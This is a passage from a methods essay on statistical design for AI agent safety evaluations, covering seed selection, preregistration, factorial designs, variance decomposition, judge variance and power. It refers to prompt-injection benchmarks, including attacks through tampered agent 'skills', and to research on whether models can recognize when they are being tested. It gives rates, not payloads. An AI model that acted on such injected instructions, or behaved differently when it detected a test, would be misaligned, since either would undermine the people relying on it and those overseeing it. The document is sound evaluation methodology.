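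Most of the advantage over McNemar's test comes from using 12 runs instead of 2. Averaging six runs per arm cuts the standard deviation of the difference from 1.7 points to 0.7. The planted defense is also unusually regular, since it stops the same attacks under every tool order. The figures come from a single set of 12 runs per agent, so they are only a rough guide to planning. For small effects, Bounite and Iklassov recommend at least eight shared keys, which took 8 to 38 GPU-hours per comparison on their hardware.

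### Choosing a favorable seed or order

All these tests assume that the tester did not choose which seeds to report by looking at their results. A developer who wants a defense to look good could try several seeds and report only the one with the best result. If the ASR is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the lowest of ten ASRs is on average about 3.2 points below the mean. Reporting the highest of ten for the undefended agent adds another 3.2 points, so a useless defense could appear to lower the ASR by more than 6 points.

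Many published effects are smaller than the 5-point range that Bounite and Iklassov produced by changing only the seed. The paper that introduced Agent Security Bench reports 39 effects of its three prompt-level defenses, each measured without repeated runs. Their median size is 2.75 points, and 32 of them are no larger than 5 points. The two studies used different models, so this comparison does not show that any particular effect was noise.

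Repeating runs and testing for significance do not prevent false improvements if the best runs are selected first. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulated this with 500 training runs that differed only in their seed. For the "new method", it drew ten runs and kept the best three. For the "baseline", it drew three at random. The difference was significant under a paired t-test in 141 to 191 of 1,000 simulations, depending on the privacy setting, compared with about 50 expected if both sets had been drawn at random. A cruder rule, which requires the two averages to differ by more than their combined standard deviations, gave 345 to 402 false improvements.

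A larger test set reduces the gain from picking the best seed. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this gain for simple prediction models on 2,047 tables of data. Picking the best of ten seeds raised the average score by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gain vanished for tables of about 5,000 rows. Averaging over keys also limits the effect of selection. For Llama-3.1-8B, if each score were an average over eight keys, the lowest of ten such scores would be only about 0.7 points below the mean.

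Neither remedy works against a favorable sorting rule, such as the reverse sorting that puts the attacker's tool last. Adding more cases with the same naming habits would not reduce this bias, because they would share it.

### Keys and analysis plans committed in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the planned analysis before the data exist. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) argues that studies of language models particularly need it, because researchers can vary prompts without limit. Researchers can also commit in advance to a minimum effect size. Reveron-Fonseca, for example, required a lead of at least 15 points before crediting a neural network's memory. The network's lead over a memory-free network that had access to the time was 3.3 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.041, which could have passed as confirmation without the threshold.

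Bounite and Iklassov propose publishing a hash of the key (a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the key) together with the claim and the analysis. The tester reveals the key with the results, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This proves only that the key existed before the publication date, so a developer could still try 50 keys in private and then publish the hash of the best one.

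Their alternative is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. If the tester announces which future number will be the key, nobody can have tried it beforehand. Bounite and Iklassov did neither in their own study. They drew the keys at random and released them afterwards, so readers have to trust that the keys were not selected.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, apply the same idea to research that uses language models to label data. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection there, because researchers can run an available model as many times as they like before registering. Thomas et al. propose that researchers instead commit to using the first suitable model released after registration. In two tasks with no real effect, they searched for combinations of model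 and prompt settings that produced a false effect. The same settings no longer produced a false effect on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other.

In the second task, about a quarter of all settings crossed the threshold, so the chosen ones did no better on the next model than settings picked at random. The protocol removed the advantage of choosing settings, but a result could still be false by chance. The protocol is also better suited to claims about data than to claims about an agent, because a developer who wants to know whether a filter protects today's agent cannot find out by testing it on next month's model.

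Studies vary in how well they can show that their plan was written before the results were seen. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put a hash of its evaluation rules in the rules file and marked the version in its change history, so that later edits would be visible. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which tested defenses against attacks on agents' memories, also relied on a dated entry in its own change history. Such an entry is weaker evidence than an outside registry, because whoever controls the history can rewrite it before publication. The memory-attack study excluded 7 of its 115 planned comparisons after seeing that one model's attack success rate was already zero without a defense. It disclosed the exclusion and reported the results both ways, with 10 significant comparisons after the exclusion and 12 without it.

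A plan does not show how many runs took place. The reporting checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) therefore includes an append-only log, a fixed limit on requests and a rule for resuming interrupted runs. These make it harder to repeat a disappointing run unnoticed, but a developer could still do so with a private copy of the harness.

Committing to a plan in advance also can't make a biased design fair. A developer who knows from a pilot that reverse sorting lowers the ASR can publicly announce that order, follow the plan exactly and still report an ASR that is too low for a claim about the agent in general, by about 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B. If the plan instead uses a future beacon number to set the order, the developer can't choose a favorable one, but this covers only the factors that the tester thought to declare.

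## Factorial designs and variance decomposition

Blocking and randomization keep a nuisance factor from distorting a comparison, but they don't by themselves show how much the factor matters. Factorial designs measure the effects of several factors in one experiment, and variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A tester can use these estimates to decide whether to add more tasks, runs, prompts or judges.

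### Crossed factors and interactions

In a full factorial design, the tester runs every combination of the factors' levels. Suppose the office assistant can have two defenses, the email filter and a warning in its system prompt. An invented experiment with 100 runs of each combination gives these ASRs:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 20% |
| Filter | 20% | 19% |

A factor's main effect is its average effect over the levels of the other factors. The filter lowers the ASR by 10 points without the warning and by 1 point with it, so its main effect is −5.5 points. The warning has the same main effect. The two defenses interact, since the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. Statisticians usually measure an interaction as half the difference between the two effects, which here is (−1 − (−10))/2 = +4.5 points. A likely reason for the interaction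 is that both defenses stop mostly the same attacks.

A tester who changed one factor at a time would never run the agent with both defenses. After finding that each defense alone removes 10 points, the tester might expect the pair to remove 20, but it removes 11. The factorial design also needs fewer runs. It uses all 400 runs to estimate each main effect, comparing 200 with the other 200. Changing one factor at a time would require 600 runs for comparisons of the same size, with 200 in each of three configurations.

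Interactions between the treatment and a nuisance factor are the most worrying. If tool order shifts the ASR equally with and without the filter, a test with a single order still measures the filter's effect correctly. But if the filter works only when the attacker's tool comes last, the measured effect depends on which order the test used.

### Fractional designs and aliasing

Every extra two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors give 1,024. A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of those combinations, but this causes aliasing, where some effects always appear together and the data give only their sum or difference.

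Suppose the tester adds tool order as a third factor but still wants only four configurations. Writing + and − for the two levels of each factor, the tester sets the order to the product of the other two signs:

| Filter | Warning | Tool order (filter × warning) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | + | 30% |
| + | − | − | 20% |
| − | + | − | 20% |
| + | + | + | 19% |

Suppose also that tool order has no effect, so the ASRs are the same as before. The average is 24.5% for the two rows with order + and 20% for the two with order −. The tester concludes that the order raises the ASR by 4.5 points, but the difference comes from the interaction between the filter and the warning. As with any confounding, more runs of the same design would not separate the two effects.

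Statisticians grade fractions by their resolution. This one has resolution III, meaning that main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are no longer aliased with two-factor interactions, but those interactions are still aliased with one another. At resolution V, both are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors. According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), the usual justification for a fraction is the effect hierarchy principle, under which the aliased interactions are small enough to ignore.

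*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a resolution IV design to test four optional components of a coding agent in 8 of the 16 combinations. The combination that the main effects predicted to be best was not among the eight, so the researchers ran it separately, which was a sensible way to check the prediction. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a resolution V design to test five on-or-off choices in training small language models, with 16 of the 32 combinations trained twice each. In that design, every pairwise interaction is aliased with one three-factor interaction.

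A fractional factorial design reduces the number of configurations but does not make a given number of runs more informative. If the effects are the same for every test case, it is as precise as a full design with the same number of runs. When switching an agent's configuration means changing one line in a settings file, as it often does, 16 configurations with 50 runs each are a better choice than 8 with 100. Fractional designs are worthwhile when every configuration needs its own server start or, as with the small language models, its own training.

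### A factorial experiment with 8,640 agent runs

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a full factorial experiment with a coding agent. The agent had to solve scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and could use published specialist models stored on its machine.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information about the specialist model | None; its name; also how to call it; also a full recipe for the task |
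| Reasoning | None; discarded after each step; kept |
| Instruction to verify the answer | Four levels, from none to "submit only if your own check is convincing" |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Language model | Three sizes of Qwen3.5 |

Each of the 432 configurations (4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3) ran five times on each of four tasks. For the three tasks on which the specialist beats the language model working alone, the score is the share of the gap between them that the agent closes.

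About 54% of the variance in these scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the other 46% from differences between configurations. These figures cover only genuine attempts, defined as runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Over all completed runs, repetition accounted for about 61%. Wiedmann and colleagues report both results because selecting runs by their score can bias the result.

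The 54% does not carry over to other experiments because it depends on how different the configurations are. A grid without the full recipe would probably have had less variance between configurations. The figure also excludes differences in difficulty between tasks, because the researchers subtracted each task's average. The noise was uneven within the experiment too. With the full recipe, every completed run on the galaxy task reproduced the specialist's score.

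Run-to-run noise on this scale makes a single run unreliable, but the researchers could still rank the factors because each level of information had 540 runs per task, which averaged out most of the noise. Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of model size, and the instruction to verify had the smallest. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect and information the second largest.

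The factors also interacted. The galaxy task is scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the mean R² from −0.43 to −0.71 for agents with no information, but raised it from −0.61 to −0.38 for agents that knew how to call the specialist. A tester who varied only the time limit could have found that extra time hurt or helped, depending on how much the agent had been told.

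Missing scores complicate such comparisons, because about 19% of runs hit the time limit before submitting and received no score. A longer limit lets some weak runs finish, which lowers the average of the completed runs even if no run gets worse. The interaction on the galaxy task remained when the researchers kept only configurations with completed runs at all three limits. But the smallest model's apparent loss from extra time disappeared when they required at least three completed runs at each limit.

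### Variance between tasks and between runs

For one agent in one configuration, the simplest model of the scores is

score of run j on task i = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is how far the task's own average lies from it, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the run. Statisticians call aᵢ a random effect because they treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population. The model has two variance components, σ_b² between tasks and σ_w² within tasks. With verdicts scored 0 or 1, σ_b² is the variance of the tasks' success probabilities, and σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p), or half the rerun disagreement. The intraclass correlation is

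ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

One run per task can't separate the two components. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed in a single run. If those 50 always work and the others never do, the ICC is 1 and a rerun would change nothing. If each attack works half the time, the ICC is 0 and a rerun would change about half the verdicts. Both cases can produce the same data, but a second run would distinguish them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per task for this reason.

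A factorial experiment that runs each configuration once cannot separate run-to-run noise from the interaction of all its factors. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), for example, crossed six factors and ran an agent once in each of the 144 combinations. An analyst can estimate the noise in such a design only by assuming that some interactions are zero.

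Each repeat also has to be a new response from the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to judge the same replies several times and at first found no variation. The service relaying the requests had returned a cached copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of the repeats.

### More tasks or more runs per task

With n tasks and K runs per task, the average score has

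variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK)

if the claim is about new tasks of the same kind. If it concerns only the tasks in the test, their difficulty is not a source of error and the first term drops out. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, call the two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy.

In an invented example, σ_b² is 0.15 and σ_w² is 0.10, so the ICC is 0.6. These values fit an ASR of about 50% with a rerun disagreement of 20%. The standard errors are in percentage points:

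| Design | Total runs | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for the tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

For a claim about tasks beyond those tested, 400 extra runs reduce the error far more when they are used on additional tasks than when they repeat the first 100. Even unlimited repeats could not bring the error below 3.9 points. Zhou and colleagues express this limit as the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance, 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which equals 1/ICC, or 1.67 in this example.

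New tasks usually cost more than new runs, because somebody has to write and check them. If a task costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per task is

K = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_p/c_g))

If writing an attack costs as much as 24 runs, the optimal number of runs per attack in the example is √(0.667 × 24) = 4. A budget of 2,800 runs then covers 100 attacks with four runs each, for a standard error of 4.2 points. The same budget covers 112 attacks with one run each, for a standard error of 4.7 points, or 82 attacks with ten runs each, for 4.4 points. The exact number of runs per attack matters little near the optimum.

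### Measured intraclass correlations

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74 among the 14 models with consistent settings. At that median, unlimited repetition could narrow a model's confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single run. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Each run was a single reply at a low temperature of 0.3, so agent runs may well have lower ICCs.

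The main evidence for agents comes from Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a test of research and tool use with three levels of difficulty. The last column follows from their variance figures, since rerun disagreement is 2σ_w².

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Rerun disagreement |
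|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a low ICC as a sign of an inconsistent agent, and conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3. But GPT-5 changed its result between reruns about twice as often, as the last column shows. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed nearly every question, which left little variance between questions. An agent that resists almost every attack would have a low ICC for the same reason, so testers should report the rerun disagreement as well.

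They also advise 8 to 16 runs per task on the easier levels and at least 32 on Level 3, because their ICC estimates fell as they added runs. Most of that fall comes from a bias in the calculation. With K runs per task, the variance of the task averages includes σ_w²/K of run noise, which they count as variance between tasks. For GPT-5 on Level 1, this error alone would raise the ICC from 0.774 to 0.796 with two runs per task, close to the 0.797 they report. Zhou and colleagues avoid this bias by subtracting the run noise, so a small pilot is more useful than the advice suggests.

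### The design effect and clustered standard errors

Repeated runs of one task are correlated, like the scores of agents in a shared simulation, so a claim about new tasks needs the same correction. With m runs per task, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For 100 tasks with five runs each and an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 500 runs are equivalent to 147 independent ones. Treating all 500 as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and multiplying by √3.4 gives the correct value of 4.1 points.

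Treating repeated runs as independent understates the standard error, and the understatement grows with the number of repeats. For GPT-4o on Level 1 of GAIA, with 53 questions and 64 runs each, it gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The design effect is about 36, so the correct standard error is about six times as large. Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula for independent runs, but their published intervals have the correct width. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the interval from pooled runs was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

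Tasks can form groups too. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that coding tasks from the same repository tend to succeed and fail together. In a security test, the groups might be attacks written from a common template. If 200 attacks come from 20 templates and the correlation within a template is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the test is about as precise as one with 54 independent attacks.

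A clustered standard error takes this into account without a separate estimate of the correlation. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the results within each group. For N scores in total,

standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals)/N

If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

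The formula estimates the variance from one total per group, so with fewer than about 30 or 40 groups it tends to underestimate the error. A randomization test on whole groups, like the one in *FDE-Bench*, is then safer.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the conclusions apply only to the levels tested, and random if those levels are treated as a sample from a larger population. The email filter, on or off, is fixed. Tasks, server starts and tool orders are usually random. A mixed model contains both fixed and random factors.

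Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random effects but temperature and the language model as fixed, because evaluators choose a model on purpose and seldom want to draw conclusions about models in general. Days are usually random effects too. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a random effect for each day lets results from a defense test apply beyond the few days tested.

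Calling a factor random adds its variance to the standard error. With prompts and judges as random factors, the model becomes

score = μ + task + prompt + judge + interactions + run

and each component is divided by the number of levels that the test averages over. Suppose the ASR varies between equivalent prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points and between judges with one of 3 points. A test with 500 tasks, one run each, one prompt and one judge has, ignoring interactions, a standard error of

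√(0.25/500 + 0.02²/1 + 0.03²/1) = 4.2 points

Without the last two terms, it would be 2.2 points. Adding tasks cannot reduce the full figure below 3.6, but splitting the same 500 runs evenly across the nine combinations of three prompts and three judges lowers it to 3.1.

The tester needs several levels to estimate such a variance. A standard deviation estimated from three servers has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate. With only two or three levels, it is more honest to treat the factor as fixed, report the result for each level and limit the claim to those levels.

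### Reliability of agent rankings

Generalizability theory, developed for educational tests by Lee Cronbach and others, applies this arithmetic to rankings. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes it as one of the field's three main theories of measurement error. The analyst chooses what the test is meant to rank, such as students or models. The conditions of measurement are called facets. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. It is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise.

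Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. For ranking models over n tasks and s scaffolds, their coefficient is

σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×task/n + σ²_model×scaffold/s + σ²_residual/(ns))

The average difficulty of a task does not affect the ranking of models, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. Interactions with the model can affect the ranking, for example when some models do better with one scaffold and others with another.

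Bjarnason and colleagues' results include an extreme interaction between model and scaffold. At the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one scaffold and by half a point in the other. Adding tasks cannot remove such an interaction. If σ²_model is 4 and σ²_model×scaffold is 2, the coefficient for a single scaffold cannot exceed 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67, however many tasks are run. Using three scaffolds would raise that limit to 4/(4 + 2/3) = 0.86.

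Hardy and colleagues found coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold. The coefficients for ranking the models themselves were between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised them by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for ranking models across different kinds of agent tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

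The low figures for models are rough. The nine benchmarks that supplied most of the runs had only two or three scaffolds each, very few for estimating a variance. Few runs were repeated, so the statistical model cannot separate run-to-run noise from the three-way interaction of model, task and scaffold. The qualitative result is much more reliable because it follows from the formula whenever the interaction is large.

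### Judges as a source of variance

A judge can be lenient or strict toward every agent, and it can also favor particular agents. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and score one another from 1 to 10. For n questions, m replies per question and K judges drawn from a panel of P, the average score of one model has

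variance = σ²_question/n + σ²_reply/(nm) + σ²_residual/(nmK) + (σ²_judge/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The judge term contains neither n nor m. For Gemini 3 Flash, the four variance components were 0.408, 0.000, 0.661 and 0.435. With one reply per question and one judge for all replies, the first three terms add up to 0.013 and the judge term is 0.435. The judge therefore accounts for 97% of the variance of the average, which has a standard deviation of 0.67 points.

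To address this, Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each of the five scores 16 of the 80 replies. The cost is the same, but differences in the judges' average leniency cancel out and the standard deviation falls to 0.12 points. Bias shared by the whole panel remains, because the method compares each judge only with the panel's average.

If one judge scores every model, comparing the scores cancels out the judge's general leniency but not its favoritism toward particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini's replies an average of 8.68 and a small Qwen model's replies 5.99. When the Qwen model was the judge, it gave both an average of 8.02. In simulated evaluations with five judgments per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotating judges.

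Anand measured this favoritism as the interaction between system and judge, using 42 combinations of model and prompt and nine judges. With one judge and unlimited questions, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

On MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 for a judge drawn from all nine models and 0.80 for one drawn from the six current models. On the other three question sets, it was between 0.83 and 0.93 for the current models. Asking the judge which of two replies is better, instead of for a score, raised the limit to 0.99 in a test with 11 systems. But a reply won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so the judge has to compare every pair in both orders.

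These results are for chat replies. An agent test in which a program checks the final state of the environment has no judge variance. The closest evidence for safety verdicts comes from Messing, who had three models judge 141 responses to hazardous prompts as safe or unsafe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreement over particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judges added 12.4%. Messing projects that using three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and gain only another 5%.

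### Logistic mixed models for yes-or-no verdicts

Adding effects to a percentage can give impossible results. If a defense lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 10 points on average, an additive model predicts an ASR of −5% for an attack that succeeds 5% of the time without the defense. The model also assumes equal run-to-run noise on every task, but the variance of a binary verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. That variance is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%.

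A logistic mixed model adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds instead:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + defense + taskᵢ

The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. A defense that halves the odds lowers an ASR of 90% to 82%, one of 50% to 33% and one of 10% to 5%. In percentage points, these effects look like an interaction between defense and attack, but on the log-odds scale the defense's effect is the same for every attack. The filter and the warning in the first example interact on both scales. If their effects on the log odds had added up, the ASR with both would have been 13%, not 19%.

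The ICC also has a different meaning on the log-odds scale, where the run-to-run variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. The ICC is then σ²_task/(σ²_task + 3.29). Hardy and colleagues calculate their coefficients on the log-odds scale, while Zhou and colleagues use the scores themselves, so the two papers' coefficients are not directly comparable.

Keller and colleagues demonstrate these mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, explains that a well-specified mixed model gives narrower intervals for new questions than simple averages do, but requires more assumptions. Mixed models also reveal differences between sets of questions with the same average accuracy. Accuracy was about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies, but the table problems had more consistent repeated answers to the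 same question and larger differences between questions.

Researchers already use this method on safety benchmarks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted logistic models with a random effect for each prompt, because the same prompts recurred across repeated runs with and without web search. These models help least when nearly all verdicts are the same. If no attack succeeds, the estimated log odds tend to minus infinity, and any finite estimate comes from the model's assumptions about how tasks vary.

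### Power and the number of runs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose a benchmark score has a standard deviation of σ between complete runs, and the tester wants to detect a difference of δ between two agents at the 5% level with 80% power. The number of runs per agent is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, or nine runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their coding experiments:

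| Difference to detect | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries are optimistic because they assume the tester already knows the standard deviation, which one or two runs are too few to estimate.

The table also applies only to a fixed set of tasks. Nine runs per agent can show that one agent is 2 points better on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would be better on new issues. For new tasks, the tester has to include the variance of the true difference between the agents from task to task. Call this σ_d², and let w_A and w_B be the two agents' within-task variances. With K runs per agent on each task, the number of tasks is

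n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_d² + (w_A + w_B)/K)/δ²

In the earlier example of two office assistants and 200 shared attacks, the total variance was 0.1475. Rerun noise contributed 0.10, which leaves 0.0475 for σ_d². To detect a difference of 2 points on new attacks, the tester would need about 2,900 attacks with one run each, 1,320 with five runs each, or 930 even with unlimited runs.

Repetition therefore helps a paired comparison more than it helps an estimate of a single ASR, because pairing has already removed most of the variance between tasks. In this example, repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of up to 3.1, compared with 1.67 for the single ASR in the allocation example.

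An underpowered test misses real improvements and tends to overestimate those it detects. Nguyen tried many changes to a small coding agent, then retested three that had led early tests by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, their estimated gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none met the criterion set in advance. The third change may still be a real improvement, since its p-value was 0.04 and the threshold was 0.025, but confirming it would require a larger set of tasks.

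## Whether controlled designs make safety claims more trustworthy

Controlled designs cost runs, time and some freedom in how to build a test. The argument that they are worth the trouble has four premises:

1. The safety effects that researchers report are often no larger than the effects of nuisance factors.
2. A controlled design separates the effect of a defense or an agent from those nuisance effects.
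3. An effect separated in this way means that the agent is safer.
4. An average over nuisance factors is informative about the agent in actual use.

Even if a tester established the first two beyond doubt, they would still know only what happens on the benchmark. The evidence is also weaker for items further down the list.

### Are reported effects no larger than nuisance effects?

Of the 39 defense effects published with Agent Security Bench, 32 are no larger than 5 points, and changing only the hash seed moved one agent's attack success rate (ASR) by that much. The seed's effect depends on the agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across seeds, so the difference between two undefended runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points. The seed alone could easily produce the median published effect, 2.75 points, in this agent. For Qwen3-8B, the ASR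 moved by only 1.5 points across four seeds, so the seed is unlikely to explain an effect of 2.75 points. The published effects come from thirteen other models, and without repeated runs nobody can tell whether the seed affects them as much as Llama-3.1-8B or as little as Qwen3-8B.

Single runs appear to be normal practice. Bounite and Iklassov report that *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, 2026) found that most papers on agent security report neither a variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank defenses wrongly. Few other results exist that could expose a mistake. Only seven of the 22 studies reviewed in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) tested a defense.

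The choice of judge can matter as much as the seed. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 agent runs. They nearly agreed on how often attacks succeeded completely (5.6% and 5.3%), but one found at least partial success in 7.6% of the runs and the other in 12.6%. Because both scored the same runs, this 5-point gap comes entirely from the judges.

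The main evidence against the premise comes from *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 155 attacks on command-line agents. In every case the user's request is harmless, but an attacker has tampered with a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and files that the agent consults. To check the stability of their results, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold three times on 60 of the cases. Attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them, and 16 of the 30 attack categories had the same number of successes in all three runs. The researchers conclude that their overall results are reasonably robust.

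That is true of the large differences in their data but not of the small ones. The three runs have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. On all 155 cases, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 points for one agent and about 3.4 points for the difference between two agents. In the Claude Code scaffold, the ASR was 15.5% for Opus 4.6 and 33.5% for GLM-5.1, a gap far too large for rerun noise to explain. In Codex, it was 41.8% for GPT-5.5 and 44.5% for GPT-5.4, a gap of four cases that a rerun could easily reverse. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, and these reruns did not vary the wording or the scoring rule.

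The noise is much worse with fewer cases. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six model-scenario combinations three times each and found standard deviations between 0 and 11.5 points. The published figures match groups of about ten and six tasks, in which one changed verdict moves the attack success rate by 10 or 17 points. The paper's overall results use 320 tasks per model and should be far steadier.

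The premise therefore holds for effects of a few points measured once on a few hundred cases, but not for effects of 15 or 20 points on the same number of cases.

### Does a controlled design separate the effect?

Bounite and Iklassov's trials with planted effects are good evidence that controlled designs can make safety claims more trustworthy. The right answer was known in advance, and the randomization test, with six runs per arm, reliably found effects of 3 points or more in Llama-3.1-8B.

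But those trials varied only the tool order, and a design covers only the factors that somebody thought to include. Bounite and Iklassov acknowledge this limitation and give the example of an ordering hidden in a software library that the harness uses. Random assignment still spreads an overlooked factor over both arms if the factor varies independently of the treatment, as server load does, but it doesn't help if the treatment changes the factor. For example, a filter that lengthens every prompt may move the defended runs to different hardware, regardless of the order in which the tester does the runs.

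A factor that never varies can also ruin a test. Even a perfectly randomized comparison of two defenses on the benchmark Shaw audited would have consisted mostly of cases without an attack. Such a test lacks what Shaw calls measurement validity, since a scenario can run without errors and still measure nothing.

If any verdict changes in an exact rerun on a deterministic server, some undeclared factor is varying. The rerun cannot reveal a factor that stays constant, so someone has to suspect such a factor before they can find it.

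*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tests an assumption in research on whether models can recognize tests. In this research, a model reads transcripts from tests and from real use and says which is which. The real-use transcripts came from a mixture of other models, which researchers had assumed did not affect the results. *EvalDetectBench* used a crossed design in which each of six models judged real-use transcripts written by all six, with about 50 transcripts per combination. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have accounted for none. Every judge rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

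This confound was large enough to change the ranking of the models. The researchers also tried a repair that others had proposed, in which the judging model rewrites the end of each conversation. The writer's identity still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance, depending on how many messages the model rewrote. A factorial design can thus measure a nuisance factor and show that a plausible repair fails, but researchers must first suspect that factor.

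### Does a separated effect mean a safer agent?

Bounite and Iklassov's largest confirmed effect came from a warning that lowered the ASR of Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 points. Part of that drop was due to inaction, since in 69% of the attacks that the warning stopped, the defended agent made no tool call and wrote out a plan in text instead.

In this benchmark an attack can succeed only if the agent calls a tool, so

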